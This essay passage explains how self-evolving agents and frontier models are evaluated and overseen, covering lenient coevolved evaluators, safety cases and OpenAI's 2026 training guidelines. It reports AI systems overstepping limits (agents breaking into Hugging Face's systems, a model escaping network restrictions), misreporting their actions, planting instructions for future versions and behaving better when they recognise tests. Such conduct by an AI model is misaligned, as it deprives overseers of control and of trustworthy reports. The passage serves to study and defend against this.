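Comparing versions is much harder if the tests change along with the agents. Pu and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and others (2026), a different group from the designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents' skills and the programs that evaluated them evolved together. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points from the evaluation, the measure for written reports eventually passed almost all of them, so it could no longer distinguish good reports from bad ones. A separate score for the agents' skills improved at the same time. The measure changed in one direction, towards leniency, as one would expect if evaluators that give high scores are more likely to survive.

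Agents can also outgrow fixed tests. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. With a fixed benchmark, later agents mostly tried small repairs and variations on their tools. In another run, the benchmark dropped problems the agents had mastered and added harder ones. The Lean checker stayed reliable throughout, so the agents could not pass by submitting false proofs.

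The researchers also kept a separate set of problems that never changed. The first agent solved 12.7% of these and an agent from generation 15 solved 45.1%, but progress was uneven. An agent from generation 2 solved 38.9%, while one from generation 9 solved only 11.9%, less than the first agent. Both had been among the high scorers on the benchmark in use at the time, so only the fixed problems could show that the later one was much weaker.

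Evaluators can also improve as they evolve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets agents and their evaluators evolve together but replaces evaluators only at set points. In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers and a model reviewed them. A reviewer from an earlier kind of system accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The Red Queen version rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that its previous reviewers had accepted. Its final reviewer accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates. This removed the obvious bias, but equal rates are correct only if the AI-written and human papers are equally good.

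Agreement with people is a more direct check. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that this agreement rose from 81% to 89% as the tests evolved. Each round of changes made the tasks harder, and a separate check confirmed that they could still be solved. Tests can therefore change without becoming less valid, provided that something outside the loop can show when they have become too lenient. The company could use a few hundred old tasks that the agent never sees, with results that engineers have checked by hand. The engineers would have to grade every new evaluator on these tasks before using it, and replace the tasks if the agent gained access to them.

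## Frontier model training in 2026 and the safety case

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model whose weights never changed. The companies that make such models train new weights for every version, and they now use their existing models for much of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* pointed out in June 2026 that public benchmarks can't show how much this speeds up AI development. The evidence therefore has to come from inside the companies.

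### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic published some of this evidence in September. Its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company rated tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop), using a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Claude leads a task at AL4, where it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.

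Nothing Anthropic measured had reached AL5. At that level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a system would identify a problem, decide what work was needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

The 26% is a rough figure. Anthropic built the index, which is still a prototype, from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's own models made the ratings. The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster by August, but that the company did not believe it had doubled the speed. Human checking is one likely reason. If people need half a project's time for decisions and review, even instant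 AI work on the other half would only double the speed. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The system works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

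In terms of the coding agent, AI now writes much of the fine-tuning script, but people still run the gate, with a lot of automated help. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of these. The verifier is therefore partly AI, and a fault shared by the agents and the models checking them could get past several checks at once.

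### Why a trained model is hard to predict

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". He means that a model is mostly the product of one simple optimisation step, repeated many times with an enormous amount of computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but nobody can fully describe how the whole system works. He writes that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and that these results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

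Pachocki's main concern is generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward a model for following written principles. This can work very well on average, but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of the values they had learned elsewhere.

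Developers can also choose training data that incline a model towards good behaviour from the start, but later training can undo this. Pachocki warns that if the model then learns to achieve very hard goals, it may bend its well-meaning reasoning until that reasoning permits whatever achieves the goal. Developers therefore cannot assume that a good result after one stage of training will survive later stages.

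Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation and probably won't develop one soon without more powerful AI. Fixing the random seed would make a training run repeatable, but would not reveal its result in advance.

### An argument in place of a proof

Without such a theory, developers have to argue from evidence. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that engineers in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

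For the coding agent, the main claim might be that it has at most a 1% chance of deleting a customer's archive in the next 100 nights. Supporting claims could be that its container blocks access to most archives, that it never attempted a deletion in 3,000 tests, and that a monitor would stop an attempt. Each claim needs its own evidence, so that a critic can see which part of the argument fails if some evidence is wrong. The case could include a proof about the container, but as a whole it would still be weaker than guaranteed safe AI because it also relies on tests and judgement.

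In 2024 Anthropic wrote that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. Anthropic thought a safety case should ideally establish a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", but doubts that safety cases for AI can easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

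Under the guidelines, developers should provide evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. They should find and repair training tasks in which a model can score well by cheating. They should isolate the model, attack their own defences to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. A monitoring system should detect known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

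According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, another team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

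One requirement, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports, is that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading answers, so that they can remove its effects. OpenAI has a practical reason to want this. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, six cases of misbehaviour the company disclosed in September included models that inserted instructions for future versions of themselves.

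OpenAI offers the guidelines as its current best practices and expects them to change. It also warns that its incident reports are individual examples and don't show how often misalignment occurs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Neither that article nor 卜's mentions a maximum probability of failure or how many runs or months a safety case should cover. A safety case without these numbers can justify a decision to continue, but it doesn't bound the risk the way the 5% claim about the coding agent's gate does.

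Even a small risk per training run adds up over many runs. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of trying to leave its container during a run, the container fails in 5% of such attempts, and the monitor misses 10% of the escapes. The chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.05% per run, or about 5% over 100 runs. But a model that can defeat the container may also be good at deceiving the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes instead, the risk over 100 runs is about 22%.

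### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI also said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions. In some tests it also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

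The model had also improved, becoming less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Someone who knew about this trade-off could have guessed that a more persistent model might overstep its limits more often, but would have had trouble predicting how much more often. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had found the regression but still planned to investigate its cause.

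GPT-6 Astra's alignment was a poor guide to GPT-6.1 Astra's. Earlier in September, Pachocki had described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be better still, and OpenAI presumably expected it to pass when it planned an October release. Even the earlier improvement was uneven, because Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

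OpenAI therefore failed to predict the problem but detected it before release. A gate outside the model's control rejected a candidate that was more capable than the incumbent and might have passed a gate based on task scores alone. This is good evidence that testing can catch a fairly common failure, but much weaker evidence that it can catch rare ones, which a few hundred test tasks will usually miss.

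### Can a model's test results be trusted?

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of test tasks and behaves well in all of those. It will exceed its authority in only 0.2% of the tests. It has a 37% chance of passing 500 tests without a single violation, compared with about 1 in 24,000 if it recognised none of them. Running more tests of the same kind would make a violation more likely to appear, but the measured rate would still be about a tenth of the real one.

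In its guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds for blocking a run. The company also relies on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. A monitor can read this text for signs that the model is planning to cheat or recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide its plans there.

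This is a reasonable reply, but Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki hopes to restore some reliability by combining this monitoring with monitors that examine a network's internal activity.

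### Evidence about one version

Even honest test results apply only to the model version tested. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR, which evaluates AI models, notes that the report covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. METR also doubts some of the survey evidence because its own research found that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get.

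Developers respond by collecting new evidence as a model changes. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Small runs can expose faults with less compute, but they are weaker evidence about behaviour that appears only in a larger run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that the company now uses safety cases and demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

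These reviews repeat the test for each new version, as the coding agent's gate does every night, so even a small chance of approving a dangerous version each time can add up.

### Safeguards while the model is learning

A test after training can't prevent harm during training. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent such harm, so it depends more on containment and monitoring during training. It runs models in isolated environments and has teams of its strongest models attack the barriers.

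In September 2026, an internal OpenAI research model (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got through a gap in the network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but that the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. The automated monitoring apparently worked much better than the human response. The automatic pause in the September guidelines would help if staff overlooked an alert, but not if they acknowledged it and then acted slowly.

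OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, after tightening its security controls and barring internet access during frontier training. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system later that month. A claim about containment is easier to check than a claim about a model's values, but it too needs rechecking as models get better at finding gaps in the containment.

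Monitoring figures are also easy to misread, because the number of actions a monitor blocks does not show how many harmful ones it misses. Anthropic's online monitor checks every agent action on its main internal platform. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Assuming every blocked action was harmful, the monitor missed about 200 harmful actions that month if it catches 99% of them, or about 21,000 if it catches half. To estimate the catch rate, Anthropic would have to plant known examples of harmful behaviour and count how many the monitor catches, though this would reveal little about kinds of harm the company had not thought of.

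### Limiting capability instead

OpenAI has since proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each threshold. For the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people can understand.

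They would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because the company calculated them with internal code.

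Perplexity is a suitable measure to set a limit on because it is an average over a great deal of text, and such averages tend to vary little between runs. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how a model will behave. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with exam questions, the split between runs did not show in the loss, from which perplexity is calculated.
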